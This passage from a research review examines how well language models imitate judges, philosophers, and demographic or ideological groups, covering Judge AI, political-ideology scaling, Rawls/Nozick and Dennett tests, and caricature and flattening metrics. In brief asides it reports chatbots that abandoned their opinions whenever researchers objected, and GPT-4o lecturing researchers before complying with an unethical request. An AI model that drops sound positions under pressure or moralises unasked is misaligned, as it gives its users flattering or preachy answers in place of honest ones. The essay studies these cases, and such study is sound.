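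Another prompt instructed GPT-4o to consider sympathy because real judges often do. In its explanations, GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's good deeds and then dismissed them. In one, it wrote that his reconciliation work "might evoke some degree of sympathy" but did not reduce his guilt. The average gap between GPT-4o and the judges shrank from 21 to 18 points, but only because GPT-4o stopped responding to precedent. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

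GPT-4o did better when it only had to describe how other people judge. Posner and Saran gave it *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. They then asked it how each judge would rule on Horvat when precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o predicted that the two judges who stick to enacted law would affirm and that two others would reverse, one because Horvat was less morally to blame and one because of the practical consequences. It predicted that the fifth, who could not decide Fuller's case, would be unable to decide this one too. Posner and Saran consider its labels for the philosophies somewhat unreliable but its predictions reasonable.

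When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to apply each philosophy, it affirmed every time. Its opinion as a realist began with a fair description of realism, under which a judge should weigh the social, political and practical effects of a ruling. It then argued that requiring specific direction would make it hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance. Posner and Saran observed that GPT-4o seemed to treat a realist as someone who explains why the law is good, not someone who departs from it when it leads to a bad result.

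That criticism is a little too strong, since a judge who cares about consequences might sincerely want Horvat convicted. The prompt was also ambiguous. Even if realism describes a judge correctly, that judge may still write a formalist opinion, as the 31 judges did. The verdicts are better evidence against GPT-4o. Most of the judges who decided this version reversed, but GPT-4o never did under any of the five philosophies. It could describe realism and use its vocabulary, but it did not decide the way realists say judges do.

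The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers under only one prompt, in which Posner and Saran asked it to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right. They count this as a step toward deciding as the judges did, but by their own description the effect was in the wrong direction, because GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. The abstract of an earlier version of *Judge AI* reported "no success" with prompting, which seems more accurate. A last prompt, which asked GPT-4o to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment, made no important difference.

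This resistance is surprising because Coan and Surden's chatbots reversed themselves whenever the researchers argued with them. Posner and Saran offer two explanations. GPT-4o may have absorbed the "official story" from judges and civics courses that judges simply apply the law, or its developer may have trained it to respect the rule of law. When they asked it to decide a case unethically, it lectured them before complying. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and both could be true.

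### Stricter formalists, with exceptions

The published version of *Judge AI* also reports results on the original task for six other models, each run at two randomness settings. In ten of the twelve runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Posner and Saran do not report trying the realist prompts on any of these six models, all of which now have successors.

Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent of the six, differed from the judges by 58 to 60 points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. It differed from the students by 33 points, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. A model that always followed precedent would differ from the judges by about 58 points and from the students by about 34, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed precedent almost every time, more consistently than GPT-4o did.

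Some other models did respond to the defendant's character. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the unsympathetic defendant at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that these models noticed cues that GPT-4o missed because it received summaries of the longest documents. But they also say that the sympathetic details appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

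GPT-4.1 came closest to the judges, differing by only 7 points on average at the higher randomness setting. At the lower setting, the sympathy effect disappeared and GPT-4.1 tended to decide against precedent. Its resemblance to the judges is probably accidental, since it depended on the randomness setting.

War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, also repeated an experiment about an ordinary car accident. An injured passenger sued the friend who was driving, and the judge had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. Nebraska allowed the full $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and similar harms, while Kansas capped such damages at $250,000. In half the versions, the judge sat in Wyoming, whose firm rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, the judge sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard, the law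 of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both people lived.

By this measure, 61 federal judges followed the law 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it every time. This time the judges did not favor the more sympathetic party. They may have disliked the cap, since 31 percent of them applied it, though the law called for it in 46 percent of their cases. GPT-4o and two Llama models also applied the cap less often than the law required.

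GPT-4.1 followed the law half the time, again resembling the judges overall. But it followed South Dakota's standard in every run and Wyoming's rule in none, whereas the judges followed the rule more often than the standard. A good imitation would depart from the law in the same cases as the judges, not just as often.

### Whether the judges are worth copying

One could reply that the judges were wrong and GPT-4o did the job better, so its failure to copy their mistakes should not count against it. Spamann and Klöhn call the influence of sympathy "bias", and whether a defendant later showed remorse has little to do with whether he aided a crime. According to *Judge AI*, three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the result they chose, though they were working under time pressure.

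Posner and Saran argue against calling GPT-4o the better judge. Since it decided like the students, they say, that would imply that students would make better judges than professionals. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But students could be better than judges at ignoring irrelevant facts and worse at most other parts of the job, so their similarity to GPT-4o on one task doesn't show which group did that task well.

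Posner and Saran have a better argument about the car accident. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages like the one in Kansas, so a judge who avoided the cap may have acted on a view of justice that many other judges share. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard always requires courts to apply the law of the shared home state. If it doesn't, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion, and GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects the designers' reading of the law.

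Whether a model is at fault for not imitating the judges depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks it to apply the law has no reason to want the judges' biases. But a lawyer who asks how 25 federal judges would vote needs a forecast that accurately reflects those biases, and GPT-4o's forecast was poor, even if every judge who spared Horvat was wrong.

### Where the models start

Except in the special prompts, these experiments gave the models a judge's role but no philosophy, so they measured a kind of default. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* estimates where that default lies politically by placing models and Supreme Court justices on one line, built from votes in 1,749 cases. Voters who usually take the same side end up close together, and those who usually disagree end up far apart. The researchers set the line's direction by fixing Antonin Scalia toward the conservative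 end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg toward the liberal end, then plotted 15 justices and 32 models.

All 32 models scored to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, who are slightly to the left of Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito on the scale. Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 Mini were among those nearest the center. A few, including Llama 3.2 1B, scored further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the Court's liberals.

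This doesn't mean that the models vote like liberal justices. In the same study they agreed with the Court's two sides at similar rates, and their votes switched between the sides far more than a typical justice's did. A voter who flipped a coin in every case would probably land near the middle of the scale too, and so to the left of Roberts. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the most liberal models on the scale, was the smallest tested, and its answers were unstable when the researchers reordered the options. The scale also puts Neil Gorsuch nearer the center than Kennedy, who was the Court's swing vote for years, so small differences in position probably mean little.

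The default also depends on the role. When the researchers asked the models to answer policy questions as US voters, every model gave answers on the Democratic side, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Part of this lean seems to come from the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In three model families, the untuned versions were mostly near the political center, while the tuned versions were well to the left. The researchers did not compare tuned and untuned versions on court cases.

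If the scale is roughly right, prompting a model to decide like Scalia or Thomas has to move it further right than any of the 32 models went by default. Prompting it to decide like Ginsburg may have to move it only a little, so a correct vote is weaker evidence that the prompt had any effect. Researchers could measure the movement by running the same cases with and without a named justice. But this would still measure only votes, and a model could reach Scalia's end of the scale by taking the conservative side in every divided case, even those where Scalia ruled against the police, such as the thermal imager case.

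## Reasoning as Rawls, Nozick and Dennett

Researchers can compare a simulated judge's votes with real rulings, but philosophers leave mainly arguments. To test whether a model can reason as John Rawls did, someone who knows his books has to work out what they imply for a question he never discussed. One pair of researchers took this approach by having models apply Rawls's and Robert Nozick's theories of justice to an imaginary society. An earlier team trained a model on Daniel Dennett's writing and asked people to tell its answers from his.

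### Two theories of justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody knows whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill, so everyone has a reason to protect whoever ends up worst off. Rawls argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last condition the difference principle and ranks it below equal liberty and fair opportunity.

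Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that inequality alone does not show that a society is unjust. Under his entitlement theory, justice depends on how people came to own what they have. They are entitled to it if they acquired it without violating anyone's rights or received it through a voluntary transfer from someone who was entitled to it. A further principle covers how to repair past injustices. Any inequality that arises from such acquisitions and transfers is just, however large. Nozick argued that the state should only protect people's rights to life, liberty and property.

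### A society of shapes

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały asked seven language models to imagine a world of sentient two-dimensional shapes. The fewer angles a shape has, the more easily it can join the Highest Council, and shapes don't choose how many angles they have. The models had to explain how to make this world just, once according to Rawls and once according to Nozick.

A model can state the difference principle, or apply it to income tax, by repeating what is in many textbooks. Textbooks don't apply the principle to pentagons, so the model has to work out which facts about the shapes matter to the theory. For a Rawlsian, one such fact is that angles are unchosen, like the talents people are born with. Asghari and Biały searched Google for each philosopher's name together with geometric shapes and found nothing relevant. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and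 Lazar criticize existing evaluations of moral competence for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments. Asghari and Biały's test avoids this problem because nobody has polled the public about the Highest Council, so a grader has to look at the reasoning.

The scenario may be more familiar than it seems, though. The inhabitants of Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel *Flatland* are also geometric figures ranked by their angles, but there the figures with the most sides rank highest. Two of the smaller models misread the prompt and treated shapes with few angles as disadvantaged, as they are in *Flatland*. They may have been following the novel, or they may have treated having less of something as worse. Researchers could check by reversing the rule or by replacing the shapes with something that isn't the subject of a famous book.

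Asghari and Biały also checked the models' familiarity with Rawls and Nozick by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, usually because its training data included that text or similar ones. A famous passage from Rawls scored between 2.3 and 4.0 on the four models they could measure, and one from Nozick scored between 3.2 and 13.9. For comparison, the opening of the Declaration of Independence scored about 1.4, and a remark by a colleague scored at least 140.

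They then graded the answers as they would grade student essays, on three levels adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals that teachers use:

- Recall means stating the theory's main ideas correctly.
- Application means using those ideas on the shapes and connecting them to one another.
- Reflection means evaluating and justifying one's own answer.

### How the seven models did

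All seven models came out in 2024 and have long since been overtaken.

| Model | Released in 2024 | Rawls: recall | Rawls: application | Nozick: recall | Nozick: application | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemma 2 27B | June | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
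| Qwen2.5 7B | September | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| QwQ-32B-preview | November | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Every model could recall Rawls's theory, but only four fully recalled Nozick's, probably because more people write about Rawls. How well a model recalled a theory did not always match how well it applied it. Claude recalled Rawls's theory but made proposals that were not specifically Rawlsian, while Gemma 2 27B described Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly.

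QwQ gave the best answers. Reasoning as Rawls, it compared the number of angles to natural talent and first proposed compensating the shapes with more angles. It then revised this answer because the difference principle also permits inequalities that help the worst off. It suggested that triangles could perhaps keep their easier access to the council if the advantages "trickle down and help the shapes with more angles as well".

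Qwen2.5 gave one of the most confused answers. It referred to "Robert Nozick's theory of justice as fairness", though "justice as fairness" is Rawls's name for his own theory, and it listed the difference principle as one of Nozick's ideas. Its solution mixed the two theories. Llama 3.1 8B similarly credited Nozick with a principle he rejected, that the worst off should be made as well off as possible.

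The grades for reflection are mostly a result of the kind of model QwQ was. The prompt didn't ask for reflection, and QwQ was the only one of the seven trained to reason at length before answering, as leading models now routinely do. Asghari and Biały acknowledge that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points. Some of their grades also look generous. They gave Llama 3.1 8B full credit for applying Rawls, although it misread the prompt and proposed giving priority to the shapes that already had the advantage.

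### Whether a Rawlsian would accept the best answer

QwQ's answer on Rawls is creative, but a Rawlsian would probably object that it uses the difference principle to justify unequal access to political office. Rawls ranked equal political liberty and fair opportunity above that principle, so a council closed to most pentagons would not become just by passing laws that made pentagons richer. The objection would be weaker if having few angles made a shape better at the council's work. QwQ suggested that shapes might differ in ability, but it did not connect this to fair opportunity in the passage that Asghari and Biały quote.

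QwQ's answer on Nozick has a similar flaw. In that answer, the system is just if, among other things, "the initial acquisition of angle counts was just". But the shapes never acquired their angles from anyone. Nozick thought people were entitled to their natural talents whether or not they had done anything to deserve them, and he would presumably have said the same about angles. QwQ was closer to his view when it wrote that it was "a bit stuck" because his theory concerns property and exchange more than equality of opportunity.

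Asghari and Biały used their own understanding of the two theories as the standard, and warn that scholars read Rawls in contradictory ways. Some see him as a defender of the postwar American welfare state, others as an ally of trickle-down economics. Graders from those two camps might mark QwQ's answer very differently.

*MoReBench* (2025) relies less on one pair of graders. It recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write scoring criteria for moral dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each set. For 150 of the dilemmas, the experts had to reason strictly within one of five ethical theories. A model then checked other models' reasoning against the criteria. The models averaged 65.9 out of 100 for Kant's ethics and 64.8 for Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much happiness it produces. They averaged 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 for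 David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would rationally agree to.

This fits the pattern with Rawls and Nozick, where models did better with the better-known philosopher. But each theory had only 30 dilemmas and its own criteria, so the experts on Gauthier may just have been stricter. Scoring answers written by followers of each theory too would help show whether a low score came from a weak model or a hard test.

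### Picking out Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser had other people judge the model's output. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote mainly about consciousness and free will and died in 2024. Strasser told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that one attraction of choosing a philosopher who was still alive was that they could ask him about the results.

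The researchers asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and collected four of the model's answers to each, without choosing the best ones. Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Judges | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
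| Ordinary research participants | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80 percent right. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

An expert who always ruled out three of the four imitations and then guessed between the remaining two answers would score 50 percent. These scores may therefore mean that the model produced about one convincing answer in every four attempts, rather than one in two. That is still impressive for GPT-3.

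The test was also easier for the model than Alan Turing's, in which the judge can ask further questions. Dennett's readers saw one short answer and could not ask for the reasons behind it. Coan and Surden's chatbots wrote competent opinions but abandoned them at the first objection. Nobody could have found this weakness by reading the opinions alone.

### What expert judges catch

The ordinary participants had a somewhat different task, which was to decide which answer came from "an actual human philosopher". They had no reason to know what Dennett thought, so they could look for clumsy or mechanical writing but not for mistakes about his views. An answer that described consciousness as a private inner glow that science can never explain might sound philosophical to them, but an expert would reject it at once because Dennett spent much of his career arguing against that idea. Someone who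 had never read Nozick would likewise see nothing wrong with Qwen2.5's reference to his "theory of justice as fairness".

The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, and with only 25 experts the three-point difference could easily be chance. A general familiarity with philosophy may have been enough for the task. The task may also have given the experts little opportunity to use what they knew. They might have noticed an answer that reached Dennett's conclusion by an argument he would not have used, but they could only choose one of the five answers. Asking them to mark the errors in each answer would have produced more information.

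Experts' expectations can also mislead them, as may have happened with the raters of simulated Supreme Court justices. On two questions, the experts preferred the machine's answers to Dennett's, perhaps because an imitation full of his most characteristic arguments seemed more authentic than what he happened to say that day.

A more recent experiment shows that a model can imitate a philosophy's voice but leave out part of its content. *StoicLLM* (Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang, 2026) trained two small models on up to 300 passages from Seneca and Epictetus, Roman-era Stoics who taught that virtue is the only true good. Three larger models then scored the answers to 100 everyday questions on eight criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5. The trained versions of the stronger model often scored above 4.5 for Stoic vocabulary and rational self-control. But no model scored above 2.2 for social duty, the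 Stoic teaching that people have obligations to all of humanity. Including example answers in the prompt barely helped.

Khan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of small models, but they did not test a large one. The questions may also be responsible. An answer about how to stay calm at work may not need to discuss humanity, and Seneca might have scored poorly on that criterion. Scoring some of his real letters the same way would have provided a baseline. If the gap is real, the models learned roughly the version of Stoicism found in self-help books, which a lay judge might well accept as the whole philosophy. Khan and colleagues say that only human experts can establish how faithful the answers are.

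### From one author to a school

Dennett could be asked whether an answer was his, but no single member of a school can confirm that an answer represents the whole school. A model can represent a school's founder accurately and still misrepresent many of the founder's followers. For example, Rawls did not think that the difference principle applied between countries, but Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who both built on his theory, argued that it should apply to the whole world. A model asked about global poverty "as Rawls" should reject their proposal, while one asked "as a Rawlsian" could reasonably argue for either side. However, if a large group of simulated Rawlsians all agreed with Rawls, the group would leave out the disagreement among real Rawlsians.

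Models tend to make philosophers too uniform. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5 impersonate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey on whether science describes the world as it really is. For the philosophers, the prompt named the position each one had chosen, such as structural realism, the view that science reveals the world's structure but not what it is made of. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answers of the real and simulated philosophers differed by only 8.9 points. But the simulated philosophers varied less from one another, and each was more consistent than real philosophers, who may accept a label without accepting everything that usually goes with it.

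Newer models have the same problem. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked for the philosophers' views on 100 questions. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' answers. The models also relied heavily on the philosophers' specialties. In a large survey of the profession, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favor an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but in the simulations the difference averaged 69 points.

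Some of this would happen even if the models had perfect information about the profession. The profiles listed each philosopher's education and interests but not their opinions. If 60 percent of the specialists in a field hold a view, the best guess about any one of them is that they hold it, and a model that always makes the best guess will predict that all of them do. Shi and Haupt also used the setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, which encourages this uniformity. A model that predicts individuals well may therefore represent the group badly.

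Researchers could test whether a model can represent a school of thought by asking it for the best Rawlsian case on each side of the dispute about global justice. Rawlsians from each side would then grade the case for their own position, as party supporters do in some tests of political imitation. They could also judge whether the opposing case was recognizably Rawlsian, because a model could produce two opposing arguments about global poverty that both have little to do with Rawls.

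## Measuring caricature and flattening

Shi and Haupt could tell that simulated philosophers were too much alike because real philosophers had answered the same 100 questions. Free text is harder to judge, because a reader who finds a simulated opinion stereotyped may simply not know many people who hold it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to measure caricature and flattening. They have mostly tested them on demographic groups and whole countries, so the results may not apply to originalists or Rawlsians.

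### Whether the persona crowds out the topic

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed an early measure of caricature in *CoMPosT*. They took from the study of drawing the idea that a caricature must both exaggerate its subject and keep it recognizable, so they called a simulation a caricature only if it did both.

They prompted GPT-4, then a leading model, to write a comment that a member of some group had posted on some topic in an online forum. For comparison, they also used two other prompts. One replaced the group with the word "person", which shows how GPT-4 writes about the topic by default. The other named the group but no topic, which shows what GPT-4 writes based on the group alone. They generated 100 comments for each prompt.

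The first test measures whether the persona's comments differ recognizably from the default ones. Cheng and colleagues converted every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a classifier on 80 percent of them to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier is right only about half the time on the remaining comments, the group's name made no recognizable difference that could be exaggerated. High accuracy isn't a fault in itself, because members of different groups do hold different opinions on some topics.

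The second test asks whether the comments are more about the group than about the topic. Cheng and colleagues picked out the words that appear significantly more often in the group-only text than in the topic-only text, and the reverse. The average embedding of each set of words gives a point, and the direction from one point to the other runs from pure topic to pure group. They then measured how closely each kind of text follows that direction and put the results into a formula:

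exaggeration = (P − T) ÷ (G − T)

P is the average for the persona's comments on the topic, T for the default comments on the topic, and G for the group-only comments. If T is −0.2, G is 0.3 and P is 0.1, then P is 0.3 above T and G is 0.5 above T. The exaggeration score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, so the persona's comments are more than halfway from the default comments to what GPT-4 writes when given only the group's name.

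Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas, covering race, gender, age and political ideology, on 30 subjects, with a general and a specific version of each subject. They also ran an interview version with 30 contentious survey questions. The classifier beat chance for every persona, and in the interviews it was more than 95 percent accurate for all of them. The exaggeration scores varied more. In the forum, they were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, they were highest for the same personas, except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona.

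General, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, with health among the worst. When the topic was computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity and activism, while the default "person" wrote about computers. More specific topics lowered the caricature scores. A broad topic may give the model little to write about, so it falls back on what it associates with the group's name. If so, a general question about the Constitution should produce a more caricatured originalist than a specific question about thermal imagers.

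The pattern also appeared in models other than GPT-4. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write self-descriptions for simulated people. The descriptions for nonbinary personas contained the most words that distinguish a group from others and varied little in meaning, while those for male personas were among the most varied.

CoMPosT compares a model's writing only with more of the same model's writing. This avoids the expense of surveying the group and allows questions its members have never been asked, but it cannot show whether a real member would say what the model wrote. A portrayal can get a low caricature score and still be a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-4's simulated women had low scores even though they wrote about vacuum cleaners and other domestic matters, which the other personas did not.

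For interpretive communities, the opposite mistake is also likely. An originalist who writes about the death penalty should discuss what "cruel and unusual" meant in 1791. GPT-4 would probably produce the same words when asked to write as an originalist on no particular topic, so a faithful opinion could get a high exaggeration score. The measure is better suited to subjects that the community's method doesn't govern, such as product reviews, where citing the framers would clearly be caricature.

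### What insiders say and what outsiders imagine

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) added human answers to the comparison in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. They argued that two features of training would make models represent groups badly. Online text seldom identifies its author's group, and when a passage mentions a blind person, for example, a sighted person may well have written it. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people imagine, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which discourages the less common opinions within a group and so leads to flattening.

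The study had 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 groups defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each group, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, Llama 2 Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then each answered 100 times in the role of a member. These runs took place in July and August 2023, and all four models are now long out of date.

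One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others asked for opinions on political subjects such as immigration and healthcare. For race and gender, the study also included judgment tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues removed phrases that revealed the group, then used six measures of whether the model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. Some measures compared words, some meaning, and some ratings on a five-point scale. For one measure, they found the insider's answer and the outsider's answer most similar to each model answer, and checked which of the two was closer.

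For the questions about life as a member of the group, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The simulated White person was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them, the person with impaired vision in 18 and the nonbinary person in 16. The political questions gave 48 comparisons per group. The simulated person was closer to the outsiders in more than half of these for the nonbinary person (32), the person with impaired vision (27), the member of Generation Z (27) and the woman (26), but in only 15 for the White person. The judgment tasks showed no such effect, probably because the answers differed little between groups.

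For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Outsiders imagining blindness think first of sight, but a blind person's opinions about immigration may have nothing to do with being blind.

There are two reasons to treat the counts cautiously. First, in many cases the insiders' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so being closer to the outsiders may not mean much. Second, some participants seem to have used chatbots. On the question about life as a nonbinary person, Wang and colleagues judged that a chatbot had probably written two of the insiders' 100 answers and six of the outsiders'. They could not filter these out reliably, so they left them in. A model's writing resembles a chatbot's, so a single chatbot-written answer could be the closest match for many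 of the model's answers. Chatbot use is unlikely to explain the result on all six measures, and for men and millennials, more of the suspect answers came from insiders.

The evidence for flattening is stronger. All four models' answers varied less than the members' answers on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five rating levels. Their nonbinary personas repeatedly described how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns. Real nonbinary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one reported using both "he" and "they".

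Wang and colleagues also tried some remedies:

- Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what members wrote. It did not close the gap, it failed for Black men on Llama 2, and it helped less with White men and women.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not restore the missing variety. At 1.4, up from the default of 1, GPT-4 wrote gibberish. Its choice of words was then as varied as people's, but its answers still fell short on the other three measures.
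- Using personas without demographic labels worked when the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas. Random biographical details, such as owning a cat named George, usually produced the most variety, though of course this does nothing to represent a particular group.

### From demographic groups to groups defined by belief

All 16 of these groups are demographic, so a group's name alone should not determine what a simulated member thinks. Labeling a simulated person an "originalist", however, should determine some of their answers, and is a problem only if it determines too many.

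Flattening is the finding most likely to carry over, because models' tendency to produce likely text does not depend on what defines the group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) provides fairly direct evidence. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real respondents to a European survey, including each respondent's country and personal values, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions that the same people had answered. The facts in the persona accounted for 19 percent of the variation in the real answers. In the models' answers, the same facts produced variation equal to 62 percent of the total variation in the real answers for Gemini and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini.

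Personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable part of people's answers, but more than half of Gemini's and about seven-tenths of GPT-5-mini's. The models relied much more on a person's stated values than the person's real answers justified. A model that knows only that someone is an originalist may likewise infer too much about their other opinions. Asking again does not solve this, because when Suchecki and Florès repeated the same persona, the answers varied only 12 percent as much as real people's answers vary for reasons the persona doesn't capture.

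It is harder to say whether misportrayal carries over to these groups, since that depends on who writes about them. Originalists publish at length and call themselves originalists, so much of the text containing the word comes from members. "Judicial activist" is mostly a critic's term, so a model asked to speak as one would have to rely almost entirely on outsiders' writing. Living constitutionalists, whose label is disputed, are probably somewhere in between. Using a person's name instead of a label would be awkward here, since a prompt that names Scalia asks for the views of only one originalist.

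Caricature also affects groups defined by belief. The conservative persona was among the most exaggerated in CoMPosT, and *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) found that partisan personas built from survey answers overstated the hostility between parties.

But models can also make such groups look too similar, or reverse their differences. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested how well 11 open-weight models predicted 1,000 Americans' answers to questions about economic inequality. The models received each person's demographic profile, including religion, and eight of their other answers. The median model reproduced 76 percent of the differences between groups in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of the differences in attitudes.

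The models did worst on religion, the profile attribute closest to a school of thought. The median model kept about 63 percent of the typical difference between religious groups in their circumstances, but none of the typical difference in their attitudes. For example, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but in seven of the 11 models, atheists were more likely to say so.

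The prompts contained useful information about attitudes, since a simple statistical model using the same facts reproduced 77 percent of the attitude differences. That model had an advantage, though, because it also learned from other people's answers to the same questions. Wang, Shan and Ku tested a set of language models that included GPT-6.1 Terra. Larger models did better than small ones, but even the best reproduced only about 60 percent of all the differences.

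### Differences that are too small or too large

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (September 2026), Chae, Choi and colleagues introduced a single number for whether simulated groups, in this case countries, differ from one another as much as the real groups do. They call differences that are too small "flattening" and differences that are too large "caricature". Wang and colleagues instead use "flattening" for differences that are too small within a group.

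The calculation starts with the share of people in each country who chose each answer to a survey question. Averaging those shares, with every country counting equally, gives a typical distribution. Chae and colleagues then measure how far each country is from it using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, or CD. Cultural divergence preservation, or CDP, compares the simulation with the real survey:

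CDP = CD of the simulated answers ÷ CD of the human answers

A CDP of 100 percent means that the simulated countries are as far apart as the real ones. The scale is easy to misread, though, because the score changes faster than the differences themselves. An invented yes-or-no question in two countries shows this:

| | Yes in country A | Yes in country B | Gap | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 100% |
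| Simulation with half the gap | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 24% |
| Simulation with twice the gap | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 484% |
| Simulation with the countries swapped | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 100% |

The last simulation gets a perfect score despite being wrong about both countries, because CDP ignores the direction of a difference. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also checking whether the countries are in the right order. Without that check, researchers using CDP could miss a reversal like the one between Catholics and atheists.

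They tested four open-weight models on six questions from the World Values Survey, covering six countries, and on a 50-item personality test, covering three. Each model simulated 300 people per country with each of three kinds of prompt, which gave eight results for each kind:

| What the prompt contained | CDP |
|---|---|
| The country only | 184–501% |
| A character developed from a one-line description | 44–99% |
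| A long profile of demographics, personality, values and habits | 14–59% |

The long profiles made the countries too similar in all eight results, but they had the lowest error in seven of the eight by a standard measure, the distance between the simulated and real answers in each country. This is possible because real countries differ much less from one another than the simulations differ from reality. Chae and colleagues calculated that erasing every difference between the real countries would introduce an error only about 9 percent as large as a typical simulation's on the values survey, and 2 percent as large on the personality test. A researcher who chose a prompt by its accuracy alone would hardly notice that it had removed the differences between countries.

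The long profiles may have had this effect because Chae and colleagues drew personality traits and values from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenya and simulated Germany had much the same mix of people. The length of a description may also matter. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added details such as education and decision-making style. In one large Qwen model, the average distance between the personas' internal representations fell by nearly 60 percent.

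The country-only prompts seem to show the opposite problem, but part of it may be flattening, in the sense of lost variety. All 300 simulated Kenyans received the same prompt, as did all 300 simulated Germans. If nearly every Kenyan chose "very proud" of their nationality and nearly every German chose "quite proud", the two countries would share almost no answers and the CDP would be very high, even though their average answers would be only one step apart.

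### The right average with the wrong spread

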